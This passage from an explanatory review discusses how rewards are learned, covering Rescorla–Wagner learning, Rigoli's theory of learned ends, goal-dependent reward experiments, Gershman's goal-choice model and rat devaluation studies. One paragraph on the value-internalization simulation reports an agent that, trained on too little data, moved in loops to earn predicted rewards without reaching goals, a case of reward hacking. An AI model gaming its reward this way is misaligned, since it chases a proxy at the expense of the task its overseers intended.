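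The Rescorla–Wagner rule simplifies the learning rule used so far by leaving out γV(s′), the value of the next situation. This matters when one cue predicts another. Rigoli describes an experiment in which animals first learned that a light came before food. They then heard a tone before the light, without any food, and began to respond to the tone too. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would leave the tone's value at 0 because no innate reward followed it, while the fuller rule gives the tone a share of the light's value. Rigoli's account works with either rule, but he notes that researchers have rarely tested such rules in experiments where animals work to obtain a cue.

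### Cues for presence and absence

A cue can also signal punishment, or signal that an expected reward or punishment will not come. Rigoli sets out the four possibilities in a table:

| | Innate reward, such as food | Innate punishment, such as a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Cue signals that it will come | Learned reward | Learned punishment |
| Cue signals that it will not come | Learned punishment | Learned reward |

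The evidence is better for the top row. A light that comes before food is the standard example of a learned reward. For learned punishment, rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue previously followed by a shock. People in a gambling task similarly avoid options whose payout appears with a cue for punishment.

Animals prefer options that produce a safety signal, a cue that no shock is coming. Nobody has yet shown that they want the signal for itself rather than for the safety it predicts. The evidence on cues that no reward is coming is mainly from one study of pigeons. The birds could choose a food cue by itself or the same cue together with a second one that had signalled the absence of food. They preferred the food cue by itself, as expected if the second cue had become unpleasant.

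The Rescorla–Wagner rule, in the simple form given above, does not explain the bottom row. Nothing follows a safety signal, so its value would stay at 0. Rigoli suggests that a cue's value may instead depend on the prediction error the cue produces. Suppose an animal gets a shock worth −1 on half of all trials, so it expects −0.5. A signal that no shock is coming raises the expectation to 0, an error of +0.5, and the signal becomes rewarding. If the animal instead gets food worth +1 on half of all trials, it expects +0.5. A signal that no food is coming then produces an error of −0.5 and becomes a punishment.

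### Can a stored estimate be a reward?

Defenders of the innate-only view can object that a cached value is by definition a forecast of reward, so it cannot also be a reward. Rigoli finds this too strict and argues that anyone asking whether a reward function can be learned at all must allow that cached values might be part of it, because a cached value belongs to the cue itself, not to the cue's link with something else. He cites devaluation tests in which rats kept working for a light after researchers had spoiled the food paired with it.

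Those tests rule out the explanation that the rats pressed the lever because they were planning to eat. But the rats may still have been following an outdated estimate, like the scientist whose pay had become worthless. To distinguish this from Rigoli's account, we have to look at what happens over many repetitions.

Suppose a rat presses a lever that turns on a light, and nothing else ever follows. If the light has an estimated value of 0.8 but no reward of its own, the estimate shrinks towards 0. If the light has a fixed reward of 0.8, the rat receives that reward every time, and pressing never loses its value. Since learned rewards usually fade when innate rewards stop, a cached value cannot become a fixed part of the reward function. Rigoli's account is more plausible if learned rewards are ends in themselves but can fade.

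Some evidence suggests that the distinction between means and ends has a basis in the brain. Rigoli describes a study of rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The results indicated that this region stores the link between a cue and the food it predicts, but not the value of the cue itself. Some researchers suspect that the amygdala handles that value, but no one has tested this.

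### Why money might be especially rewarding

In 1953, the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed that a cue becomes more rewarding if it has been followed by several kinds of innate reward, such as food and water, rather than just one. Psychologists call such cues generalized reinforcers, and their usual examples are money, high grades and praise. The idea is appealing because money can still help a person who has just eaten but is cold or thirsty.

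Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes that a learned reward is worth more when it is useful in more contexts, even if it leads to the same reward in all of them. On this view, money is worth more to someone who can buy bread with it in several towns than to someone who can use it in only one.

His model has three levels. Basic values are innate rewards and punishments. Contextual values are things that lead to basic values in particular circumstances, such as a token that can be exchanged for food only inside an experimental chamber. Ultimate values are general aims or rules, such as "seek money" or "do not lie", that lead to basic values in many contexts.

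Rigoli illustrates the model with Alexander the Great, who is choosing between a life of conquest, philosophy or luxury. Rigoli invents a probability that each life will bring a basic reward, such as admiration, in each of three places:

| | Battlefield | Palace | Public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

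In the model, Alexander selects the way of life that is most probable given that a reward has occurred. If he spends equal time in each place and starts with no preference, this is the one with the highest average reward. He therefore chooses conquest as a means to reward, but then pursues it as an end everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli supposes that the comparison happens outside awareness, so Alexander would notice only that he wanted to conquer.

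There is little direct evidence for either explanation of money's appeal. Rigoli relies on a 1966 review to assess Skinner's explanation and reports modest support at best. Rigoli's own explanation fits some circumstantial evidence, but no one has tested it systematically. We can't separate the two explanations by observing everyday life, because money buys many kinds of things in many places. An experiment could compare a token that buys both food and water in one chamber with a token that buys only food in several chambers, while keeping total reward the same.

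Lehner, Balsters and colleagues (2017) studied how cues for a reward affect the actions people take to get it. In *Monetary, Food, and Social Rewards Induce Similar Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer Effects*, they report that cues for money, food and social rewards had similar effects. This is weak, indirect evidence against the idea that money has a special power, but they were not testing Skinner's explanation or Rigoli's.

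Abstract ends are harder to explain, since experiments on conditioned reinforcement use concrete cues such as lights and tones. Rigoli imagines a person who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. The person might infer that these all show respect for tradition, and then aim to respect tradition in new situations. A scientist might similarly move from wanting particular results to wanting to find things out. Rigoli stresses that this is speculation.

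### Learning rewards from other people

Many of the innate rewards that make other things rewarding come from other people. If parents give a child cake or approval for passing exams, passing exams can become rewarding, just as a light that comes before food can.

Children also learn by watching. In a 1963 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children watched a film of someone attacking a doll. Children who saw the attacker rewarded were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who saw no film, and those who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. But the children may already have cared about such rewards and punishments, and learned only a means of getting or avoiding them.

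A 1976 experiment by S. J. Arenson comes closer to showing that a learned reward can become an end in itself. Some children performed a task and saw a visual cue followed by a reward, while others only watched this happen to someone else. Both groups later worked more for the cue alone than children who had seen neither cue nor reward. However, nobody has repeated this kind of experiment after making the original reward less desirable, so the children may still have wanted the cue because it predicted the reward.

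Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, report no evidence that other animals learn rewards by watching. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* gives some reason to doubt that the ability is uniquely human. When one cue already predicts food, an animal normally learns little about a second cue that appears with it, because the food causes no prediction error. In this study, rats did learn about the second cue if a partner also received a reward, but not if the partner was absent or was the only one rewarded. The researchers measured how the rats responded at the food trough, so the study doesn't show that rats would work to obtain the cue.

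People might also adopt an end simply because they see others pursue it, even if nobody gets a reward. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning. Much imitation has other explanations. People copy each other's expressions automatically, and a child may take up a friend's game to bond with the friend. These explanations work less well when a child is alone and adapts its actions to achieve what someone else was trying to do.

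Experiments that isolate this kind of learning are hard to design. In one study, people chose for a partner between small rewards soon and larger ones later, and learned after each choice what the partner preferred. Their own preferences then moved towards the partner's, but the partner's approval may have acted as a reward. In another, people favoured a cue more after seeing someone else choose it, but the cues led to money, so people may have taken the other person's choice as a hint about how to earn it.

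Rigoli finds the best evidence in a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct response did not improve their performance. It did after they had watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing. The children had never exchanged a disc for anything, so Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself.

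The experiment is good evidence that watching others can make an object rewarding, but the children could still have wanted the discs as a means to something else. A child might assume the discs are useful for something, or want one to fit in.

Rigoli and Lennon suggest that people are most likely to adopt the ends of those they are most likely to imitate. These tend to be people who are similar to them, skilled or of high status. Children are especially likely to imitate someone who intends to teach them. A medieval French serf, for example, would probably have imitated other serfs more than nobles, who had higher status but seemed too different. Imitation can also preserve an end after its original rewards have gone. When circumstances change, most people still have their old values, and others continue to copy them. This could explain why some rituals and taboos survive with no obvious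 function.

### Learning to reward oneself

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models how a learner might keep its values when parents and teachers are no longer there to praise it. The agent learns to predict a caregiver's approval, then uses that prediction as its own reward when the caregiver is gone.

The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares containing a green square and three obstacles, all in random positions. It has 20 steps in each episode and can turn or move forward. Moving forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reaches the green square. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes.

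An ordinary reinforcement learner mastered the task but quickly stopped reaching the green square after the caregiver left. Moving forward then brought a penalty and no reward, so the learner did best by staying where it was.

The internalizing agent had a second neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

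Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is only the penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the reward the network predicts. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. A move onto the green square gives −0.045 + 0.4 = 0.355 while the caregiver is present, and this total stays the same after the caregiver leaves if the network's prediction is accurate. This agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver never left.

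Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested the agent on harder grids. They trained it with one obstacle and then gave it grids with five, without a caregiver. They compared it with a "frozen" agent, which had the same training but could no longer learn, and an "oracle", which still received the caregiver's actual rewards. The internalizing agent did significantly better than the frozen agent and not significantly worse than the oracle. With only ten runs of each, the lack of a significant difference from the oracle is weak evidence that the internalizing agent matched it.

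It could adapt because predicting the reward for one action is easier than learning a whole route. The network could still recognise success in an unfamiliar grid, so the agent could use its predictions to learn new routes. The overall pattern was the same in a set of hand-designed grids, although in one of them every agent already did about as well as possible.

In another version, a second character was trying to reach the green square, but a boulder blocked its path, and only the agent could move the boulder. The caregiver rewarded the agent when the second character arrived. After the caregiver left, the ordinary learner stopped helping, while the internalizing agent kept helping in new grids.

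The method failed when the network was trained on only a twelfth of the usual data. The network's predictions were inconsistent, and the agent learned to move in loops that earned predicted rewards without reaching the green square. Its internal reward rose while it reached fewer goals, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Each doubling of the feedback data reduced the network's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when further feedback is no longer worth providing.

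More feedback would not help if the caregiver rewarded the wrong thing. A caregiver might praise the agent for moving the boulder, because that completes the agent's part of the job. The agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal, even though the caregiver valued it only as a means.

Unlike a cached value under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the agent's internal reward did not fade after the caregiver left, because the network learned only from rewards it received while the caregiver was present. If it had treated the caregiver's absence as a series of zero rewards, its predictions would have fallen too. The simulation shows one way values can outlast praise, but not that children learn this way.

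### The scientist after retirement

Suppose the scientist retires and sets up a small laboratory at home. Nobody pays her or hears about her results, but she is still pleased when an experiment works, and she starts planning the next one. On Rigoli's account, years of pay and praise have added success itself to her reward function. Success is no longer also a means to other rewards, as it was during her career, but she still values it enough as an end to buy a new instrument and learn how to use it.

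The innate-only view also allows for some enjoyment until her estimates adjust to her retirement, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts little more. With α at 0.3, a cached value of 1 falls below 0.2 after five successes without pay or praise, and with α at 0.05 it does so after 32. If she still wants to experiment after twenty years and hundreds of successes, something other than this lag must explain it.

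She may have internalized her teachers' standards, so that she now rewards herself for work they would have praised. Byrnes's approval reward is a similar idea, except that her pleasure would come from an innate social drive. Or she may simply be curious and never have needed the pay. Rigoli cites evidence that people form their ethical values early and mostly keep them, which suggests some learned rewards are very persistent. But a taste for laboratory work probably develops later than a sense of right and wrong, so this evidence may not apply to it.

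Wanting to experiment is also different from enjoying it. People in the late stages of addiction, for example, may crave a drug that gives them little pleasure. Rigoli says that his account is about wanting, so it is better at explaining why the scientist keeps experimenting than why she is pleased.

In Rigoli's model of ultimate values, the scientist's mood depends on how often her chosen way of life brings innate rewards. He gives the example of people who believe their purpose is to suffer for their sins. They may pursue it with great energy and still be unhappy. By the same reasoning, the scientist should enjoy her work less now that nobody praises it, even if she works just as hard. If she enjoys it as much as ever, either the work still brings an innate reward, such as the pleasure of solving a puzzle, or the model is wrong about mood.

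## The view that current goals decide what is rewarding

Suppose the scientist tries to grow a crystal for the first time, and is delighted when one appears after a month. Nobody has ever paid or praised her for a crystal, so it can't have become rewarding the way a light does when food follows it. On the third account of her pleasure, the crystal is rewarding simply because she set out to grow one. If she had been trying to keep the solution clear, the same crystal would have annoyed her.

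The other two accounts can also explain her delight. She may expect colleagues to be impressed, or the crystal may resemble earlier successes that brought praise. But both explanations depend on some other reward, while the third account needs only her current goal. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) treat outcomes like the crystal as a third class of reward, alongside innate rewards and those learned by association.

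### From bodily needs to chosen aims

A video game can give a learning program points for every level it completes, but the natural world provides no such points. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace reaches the brain as a sensation, and the brain has to work out how good it is. They call this the reward paradox. Evolution can determine how good or bad hunger and fatigue are, but it can hardly have determined how a committed vegetarian values a hamburger.

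Their solution extends the homeostatic model, in which reward is how much closer the body's state moves to its set points. They suggest that people also learn set points for things such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. If the scientist wants four crystals and has one, getting another reduces her distance from the goal from 3 to 2 and gives a reward of 1. If she wanted none, getting another would increase the distance from 1 to 2 and give a reward of −1.

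Goals also simplify planning. A high-school student who tried to maximise reward would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. Juechems and Summerfield propose that she first picks a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then does whatever brings it closer, such as studying for her exams instead of seeing friends. Honeybees may find their way home by a similar method, remembering how home looks and moving so that their view matches the memory. Goals may also affect which differences a person notices. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a walker for whom all routes to a park are equivalent until she wants coffee on the way.

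Set points fit some aims better than others. Under the distance formula, a fifth crystal would be a punishment, like too large a meal. But most people are pleased to do better than they planned. Money raises the same problem, since people who get richer often want more. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study in reply, which found that New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even when customers were plentiful. The drivers evidently had a target, but that doesn't mean they would have disliked extra money. The theory could avoid the problem by counting only shortfalls, so that anything beyond the target is neutral.

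Juechems and colleagues tested the idea by having people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal. Participants tended to choose the scarcer animal, and activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so anyone trying to earn the most money would have chosen similarly. Juechems and Summerfield call this evidence preliminary and accept that some behaviour depends on liking alone, as when someone who is full takes another bite of dessert.

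### Making an arbitrary pattern rewarding

Molinaro and Collins tested whether a goal can make a meaningless image work as a reward. Students learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each of six pictures. Each picture appeared 12 times in a block of 72 trials. In some blocks, pressing the correct key showed "+1" and pressing a wrong key showed "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract patterns, one labelled as the goal and the other as the non-goal, and pressing the correct key showed the goal pattern. The students then pressed a separate key to collect the point or the goal pattern.

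The most direct test is in the supplement to Molinaro and Collins (2025), a preprint of the same paper. The patterns changed on every trial, so none could gain value through repeated pairing with anything. The 90 students still chose the correct key 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With points, they chose it 80% of the time.

This shows that people can learn from an outcome that became desirable only seconds earlier, but not quite that the outcome was a reward. The students could also tell from the goal pattern which key was correct, and they could have memorised that without finding the pattern rewarding. Molinaro and Collins cite earlier evidence that learning from such goals involves the brain's deep reward circuits, which makes memorising less likely to be the whole explanation.

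### From a goal held in mind to a stored rule

Molinaro and Collins attribute the students' lower accuracy with goals to the limits of working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A student has to remember the current goal and compare each outcome with it, which leaves less capacity for learning the keys.

They propose that practice reduces this effort in two steps. The person first compresses the goals into a simpler reward function that keeps only what they need to recognise success, such as "all the goal patterns are purple". This reward function then moves into long-term memory, where the person can apply it without effort. For example, a beginner at chess might aim for particular positions, then learn to aim for control of the centre, and eventually recognise good positions automatically.

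If this is right, learning should get harder as the number of goals increases. The first experiment, with 54 students, used one, two, three or four pairs of patterns per block. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of pairs rose. Even with one pair, it was lower than with points. The students recognised goal patterns equally well in all these blocks, and only one pair mattered on any trial, so the extra difficulty came from goals on other trials. But the patterns might have interfered with each other in memory.

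The second experiment, with 51 students, kept the number of goals the same and varied how easily a rule could summarise them. Each block used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, one feature separated goals from non-goals. For example, all the goals might be filled in. In others, the students had to consider all three features. They learned the keys better when one feature was enough, by an estimated 3 to 13 percentage points.

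In the easier blocks, the students also made fewer mistakes about which figures were goals, which could have helped them learn. The advantage remained when Molinaro and Collins controlled for such mistakes the last time the same picture appeared. Compression is therefore a reasonable explanation, although nobody observed the students forming a rule.

Four further experiments, including the one with constantly changing patterns, tested other explanations:

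| Students | Goal patterns | Correct keys |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | New on every trial | 67% (80% with points) |
| 93 | Same pair throughout | 77% (80% with points) |
| 51 | Same pair on 75%, 50% or 25% of trials, otherwise new | 66%, 61% and 64% |
| 51 | Labels fixed, or swapped on half the trials | 62% and 55% |

Keeping the same pair throughout nearly closed the gap with points, and by the end of each block there was no significant difference. The students also came to like the goal pattern more. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.05 above the non-goal pattern at first and 0.65 above it by the end. This looks much like a learned reward on Rigoli's account, except that the pattern started as a goal rather than as a predictor of food.

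More repetition brought no consistent improvement, as the third row of the table shows. This is evidence against the idea that a goal pattern simply gains cached value each time it appears. Molinaro and Collins suggest that there were too many patterns for the students to find a rule. They accept that repetition probably helps when there are only a few goals.

The last row suggests that past goals matter as well as current ones. The goal pattern was clearly labelled in every trial, so a student who relied only on the current label should have learned just as well when the labels swapped. The students did worse, perhaps because a pattern that had recently been a goal was still somewhat rewarding. If so, a scientist who has pursued one kind of result for years might still enjoy it for a while after changing her aims. None of the experiments tested whether a goal pattern stays rewarding after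 the task ends.

Molinaro and Collins also fitted learning models to the students' choices in the first two experiments. The models used the usual prediction-error rule, with additions for forgetting and habit. Of the models that let one parameter differ between kinds of block, the one with different learning rates fit best. This suggests that having to evaluate goals made the students learn less from each outcome, rather than just making their choices more careless.

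A second model used a single learning rate and adjusted it by how quickly the student collected rewards in that kind of block. Molinaro and Collins compared the two models by AIC, a score that favours a close fit but penalises extra parameters. The models scored about the same in the first experiment, with a difference of 0.91, and the speed-based model scored better by 5.95 in the second. It also scored better than a model in which collection speed affected the randomness of choices, by more than 8 points in each experiment. A third alternative, which adjusted the learning rate by how quickly students chose a key, scored worse than the speed-based model by 5.32 in the first experiment and 7.10 in the second.

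Students who recognised success faster in one kind of block also tended to learn better in it. Molinaro and Collins propose that quick recognition may free working memory for learning. But students who have learned the keys also know when to expect the goal pattern, which could be why they collect it faster. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and there is not yet a formal model of how people compress a set of goals.

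### Why an option's worth depends on its alternatives

People are happier to get $1 when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. This can lead them to make bad choices. In one experiment, 800 people first learned about options in pairs. One option paid 10 points a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.5, but it was the worse of its pair. Another paid 1 point three-quarters of the time, for an average of 0.75, and was the better of its pair. When people later chose between these two, they picked the one averaging 2.5 points only 42% of the time.

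A common explanation is range adaptation, on which the brain rescales each outcome so that the worst in its set counts as 0 and the best as 1. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose instead that people reward themselves for making the best available choice:

reward = ω × success + (1 − ω) × points

Success is 1 if the option was the best of those on offer and 0 otherwise. The weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, determines how much success counts compared with points.

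In an experiment designed to distinguish the two explanations, participants learned about two sets of three symbols. In each set, one symbol was worth about 14 points, one 50 and one 86. The three symbols in each set appeared together 20 times. The 50-point symbol also appeared 20 times with only the lowest-value symbol in the first set, and 20 times with only the highest-value one in the second.

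Under range adaptation, both middle symbols have a value of 0.5, since 50 is halfway between 14 and 86. Under the success model, the first middle symbol should be worth more because it was often the best option. Suppose ω is 0.5 and 50 points count as 0.5. A middle symbol then gives 0.75 when it is the best option and 0.25 when it is not. The first middle symbol was the best option half the time, so it averages 0.5, while the second never was, so it averages 0.25.

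The 50 participants behaved as the success model predicts. They chose the first middle symbol over the second 76% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, they valued the first at 56 on average and the second at 39, although both were worth 50. The success model was the best fit for about 83% of participants, and range adaptation for about 9%.

Range adaptation could still explain the result if participants treated each pair as a separate set. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a version with 50 people in which the unavailable symbol stayed on the screen with its points visible. They found the same pattern, and found it again when they repeated the original experiment with 55 new people. Evidence from earlier experiments by other researchers is weaker. Across three data sets with 935 people in total, the success model did better in two, but range adaptation did slightly better in the third.

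The new experiment is strong evidence against range adaptation, but weaker evidence that goals explain the preference. A person who only tracked how often each symbol did better than the alternatives would also prefer the first middle symbol. Molinaro and Collins assumed that everyone's goal was to choose the best option, and did not vary it.

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, varied people's goals by asking them to pick either the best or the worst of several options. Across three behavioural studies and a brain-imaging study, an option's fit with the current goal explained choices and brain activity better than its reward value did. They also found separate brain signals for expected reward, so a goal does not seem to replace a person's other rewards.

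### Where the goals come from

If goals make outcomes rewarding, something must determine which goals a person adopts. On the standard theory, people choose goals for the reward they expect from them. Juechems and Summerfield cannot give that answer, because on their theory reaching a goal is rewarding only once a person has adopted it. They admit that the argument becomes circular. To avoid this circularity, people would need some standard for choosing goals that does not depend on a goal.

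Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people may reason backwards from their needs. A person needs food, so she wants money, then a job, and then a law degree. This gives the chain a starting point, but it also makes the law degree a means to food, as it is on the innate-only view. They also suggest that people take goals from friends and advertising, but this does not explain why a person adopts some of these goals and ignores others. They think the choice is partly arbitrary and partly related to the person's sense of identity, and concede that they do not know how it works.

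An earlier review, *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, says that goals get their value from novelty and from the appeal of things like food. Neither source depends on a goal the person has already chosen, so the account avoids the circle. But on this account goals get their value from other rewards, so they cannot be the source of all reward.

### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

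*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a standard for choosing goals that favours no particular kind of goal. In the model, agents choose the goals they expect to turn out better than they have estimated.

Each goal is a situation the agent might reach. Once the agent chooses a goal, it receives a reward of 1 in that situation and 0 everywhere else, so choosing a goal means choosing a reward function. In ordinary planning with subgoals, by contrast, the reward function stays the same, as when an animal chooses a group of trees and then picks their fruit. Gershman compares choosing a goal to deciding to have a baby, which can change what a person finds rewarding.

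An agent that chose goals by their value would keep picking the easiest one. If it had solved a maze, it would stay at the exit and collect the reward again and again. Gershman therefore has the agent choose by U, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it can expect while pursuing the goal:

U = expected value of (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

Here δ (delta) is the prediction error at each step. Writing V̂ for the agent's estimate of value, the first three terms are:

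δ₀ = r₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₁ + γ²V̂(s₂) − γV̂(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₂ + γ³V̂(s₃) − γ²V̂(s₂)

When we add these up, the γV̂(s₁) in the first line cancels with the −γV̂(s₁) in the second, and γ²V̂(s₂) cancels in the same way. Continuing the sum leaves only the discounted rewards and the starting estimate, −V̂(s₀). The last uncancelled estimate shrinks to nothing because γ is below 1 and the estimates have a finite limit. The expected sum of discounted rewards is the true value V, so

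U = V − V̂

A goal therefore attracts the agent to the extent that the agent underestimates it:

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | Attraction U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable but underestimated | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impossible, and known to be | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overestimated | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The first goal becomes less attractive with experience. If each attempt closes half the gap between the estimate and the true value, U falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125. The scientist would lose interest in growing crystals once she could do it reliably, and would look for something else she was better at than she thought.

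The derivation assumes that V̂ stays fixed while the agent adds up the errors. Real learners correct their estimates along the way, so Gershman requires that the estimates change only slowly. The agent cannot calculate V − V̂ directly, because it does not know V. If it did, it would correct its estimate and the difference would disappear. To use the formula, it would have to predict its errors some other way, perhaps by noticing that goals of a certain kind usually turn out better than expected. Gershman mentions an existing algorithm that learns to estimate expected errors for individual actions.

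People also return to things they have mastered, such as a favourite walk. To allow for this, Gershman combines U with ordinary value. If w is the weight on value, a goal's score is wV + (1 − w)U, which simplifies to V − (1 − w)V̂. With w at 0.2, the underestimated goal in the table scores 0.56 and the mastered one 0.18. The agent would pursue the first for now but still have some reason to return to the second.

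The proposal also limits self-deception. An agent that can choose its own rewards might decide that everything is wonderful. But it would then come to expect this, its prediction errors would fall to 0, and nothing would attract it.

Gershman's answer avoids the circularity, but only by giving the agent one standard it did not choose, a preference for doing better than expected. This resembles Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, where improvement is rewarding whatever the agent is improving at. Because the standard applies to any goal, it allows odd ones, such as that of Bruce Masters, who set a record in 2014 for visiting 46,495 pubs. For the same reason, it cannot explain why someone prefers medicine to law if they underestimate both equally.

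Several findings fit the proposal. In a gambling task, people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were. People prefer payments that increase over time, even when the total is lower. They also choose tasks on which they are improving over tasks that are too easy or too hard. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests, as the proposal predicts if they expect the results to be worse than their estimates.

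The most relevant evidence comes from children aged four and five. When an experimenter told them to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When the experimenter suggested they play a game to get a pencil, they tended to choose one they had to jump for. Gershman proposes that they did so because jumping has a less predictable result and teaches them more about what they can do. But the children may just enjoy jumping, and the study did not measure how well they expected to do.

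Researchers collected all these findings for other purposes, and many have other explanations. Nobody has yet tested whether expected prediction error predicts which goals a person will choose, whether differences in w explain why some people seek new challenges more than others, or whether dopamine, which signals prediction errors, has any causal role in choosing goals. Gershman has also not turned the proposal into a practical algorithm, so it is unclear how well it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

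## Do people and animals want money and tokens for themselves?

Suppose a chimpanzee has learned to trade plastic chips for peanuts, and then peanuts begin to make it ill. The three accounts of learned reward make different predictions about whether it will keep collecting chips.

If all reward is innate, the chips were valuable only as a means to get peanuts and are now worth nothing. The chimpanzee should give them up at once if it judges their worth by imagining the trade and the peanut that follows, but if it relies on a cached value, it will carry on until experience corrects that value.

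If learned rewards become ends in themselves, the chimpanzee should still want the chips when it can no longer exchange them for peanuts. It should want them less than before, because they used to be a means to peanuts as well.

If current goals determine what is rewarding, whether people and animals want money or tokens for their own sake depends on the goal. A chimpanzee that only wanted chips to get peanuts has no use for them once they can't be exchanged, but a child who is saving coins to fill a jar might keep saving even if every shop closed.

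Devaluation tests are the usual way to check such predictions.

### Why persistence alone does not decide the matter

Suppose a rat has repeatedly seen a light come on before food, and the light now has a cached value of 0.8. In a different cage, the experimenter feeds the rat the same food and then makes the rat ill, and from then on it refuses the food. The light's cached value is still 0.8, because the rat has not seen the light since and nothing has corrected the value.

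The rat now finds a new lever that turns on the light with each press but brings no food. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the first press gives the lever a value of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. The light's value falls by a tenth, to 0.72, because no food follows it. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the light were instead a lasting reward of 0.8 that predicted nothing.

| Presses | Value of light | Value of lever | Value of lever if the light is a lasting reward |
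|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The lever gains value over the first nine presses even when the light is only an outdated prediction of food that the rat no longer wants. So a rat can learn a completely new action to get such a cue, and for the first few presses it would behave much the same as if it wanted the light for its own sake.

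Outdated estimates do affect real animals. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press levers for sucrose pellets, and some then came to associate the pellets with nausea. When the levers delivered nothing, these rats pressed as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Like the rats that kept pressing a lever after they were full, they had not yet experienced what pressing now led to. They pressed less once the levers delivered pellets again.

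### Cues that outlast their food

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran a devaluation test on a cue. As Rigoli describes it, rats first saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which causes sickness. Even after this, the rats pressed a lever that turned on the cue but brought no sugar.

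Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, but an outdated estimate would explain the pressing just as well. The result is harder to reconcile with the view that current goals determine what is rewarding, because a rat that no longer wants sugar has no obvious goal that the cue would serve.

In 2007, Burke, Franz and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. A cue came before three flavoured pellets. Some rats then ate these pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and immediately received a lithium chloride injection. The others received the same injections but ate the pellets on different days, so they had no reason to connect the two. After two or three sessions, the first group stopped eating the pellets.

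In the test, one lever or chain produced the food cue for one second, and another produced a control cue. Rats in both groups worked more for the food cue, and spoiling the pellets made no significant difference. With only 11 rats, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. However, spoiling the pellets also made no difference in another 12 rats used as controls in a brain-damage experiment.

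Burke and colleagues also tested whether a cue makes a rat think of a particular food or simply seems good. They used the fact that animals learn little about a new cue when an existing one already predicts the food. Five rats learned that one light came before, for example, banana pellets and another before grape pellets. The rats liked both flavours equally. The researchers then added a different sound to each light and followed both combinations with banana pellets.

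The sound that accompanied the banana light gave the rats no new information. The sound that accompanied the grape light signalled that the flavour would be banana, but the light already predicted that something good was coming. The rats worked for this second sound about as much as for an ordinary food cue, and significantly more than for the first sound. A cue can therefore become attractive even if the only new information it gives is which food is coming.

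Burke and colleagues summarise a follow-up study in which rats would not work at all for the sound that predicted only a flavour after the food was spoiled. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex would not work for this sound either, but they still worked normally for an ordinary food cue. An ordinary cue therefore seems to attract rats in two ways. It makes them think of a specific food, which motivates them only while they like that food, and it has a more general appeal that remains even when they don't.

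Rigoli cites this study as evidence that the brain separates means from ends. It shows that rats have two kinds of value for a cue. But the cue's general appeal could be a cached prediction of food, so the study may separate planning from caching rather than means from ends.

Damage to the amygdala removed both kinds of appeal. Rats with this damage showed no preference for the food cue over the control cue, whether or not the food had been spoiled. Rigoli treats the amygdala's role in making cues valuable as untested, but this result is at least relevant, since only general appeal should remain after the food is spoiled. But the researchers damaged the amygdala before training, so rats may need the amygdala to learn a cue's value rather than to store that value. Some of the damage also reached a neighbouring area.

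### A cue for a cue

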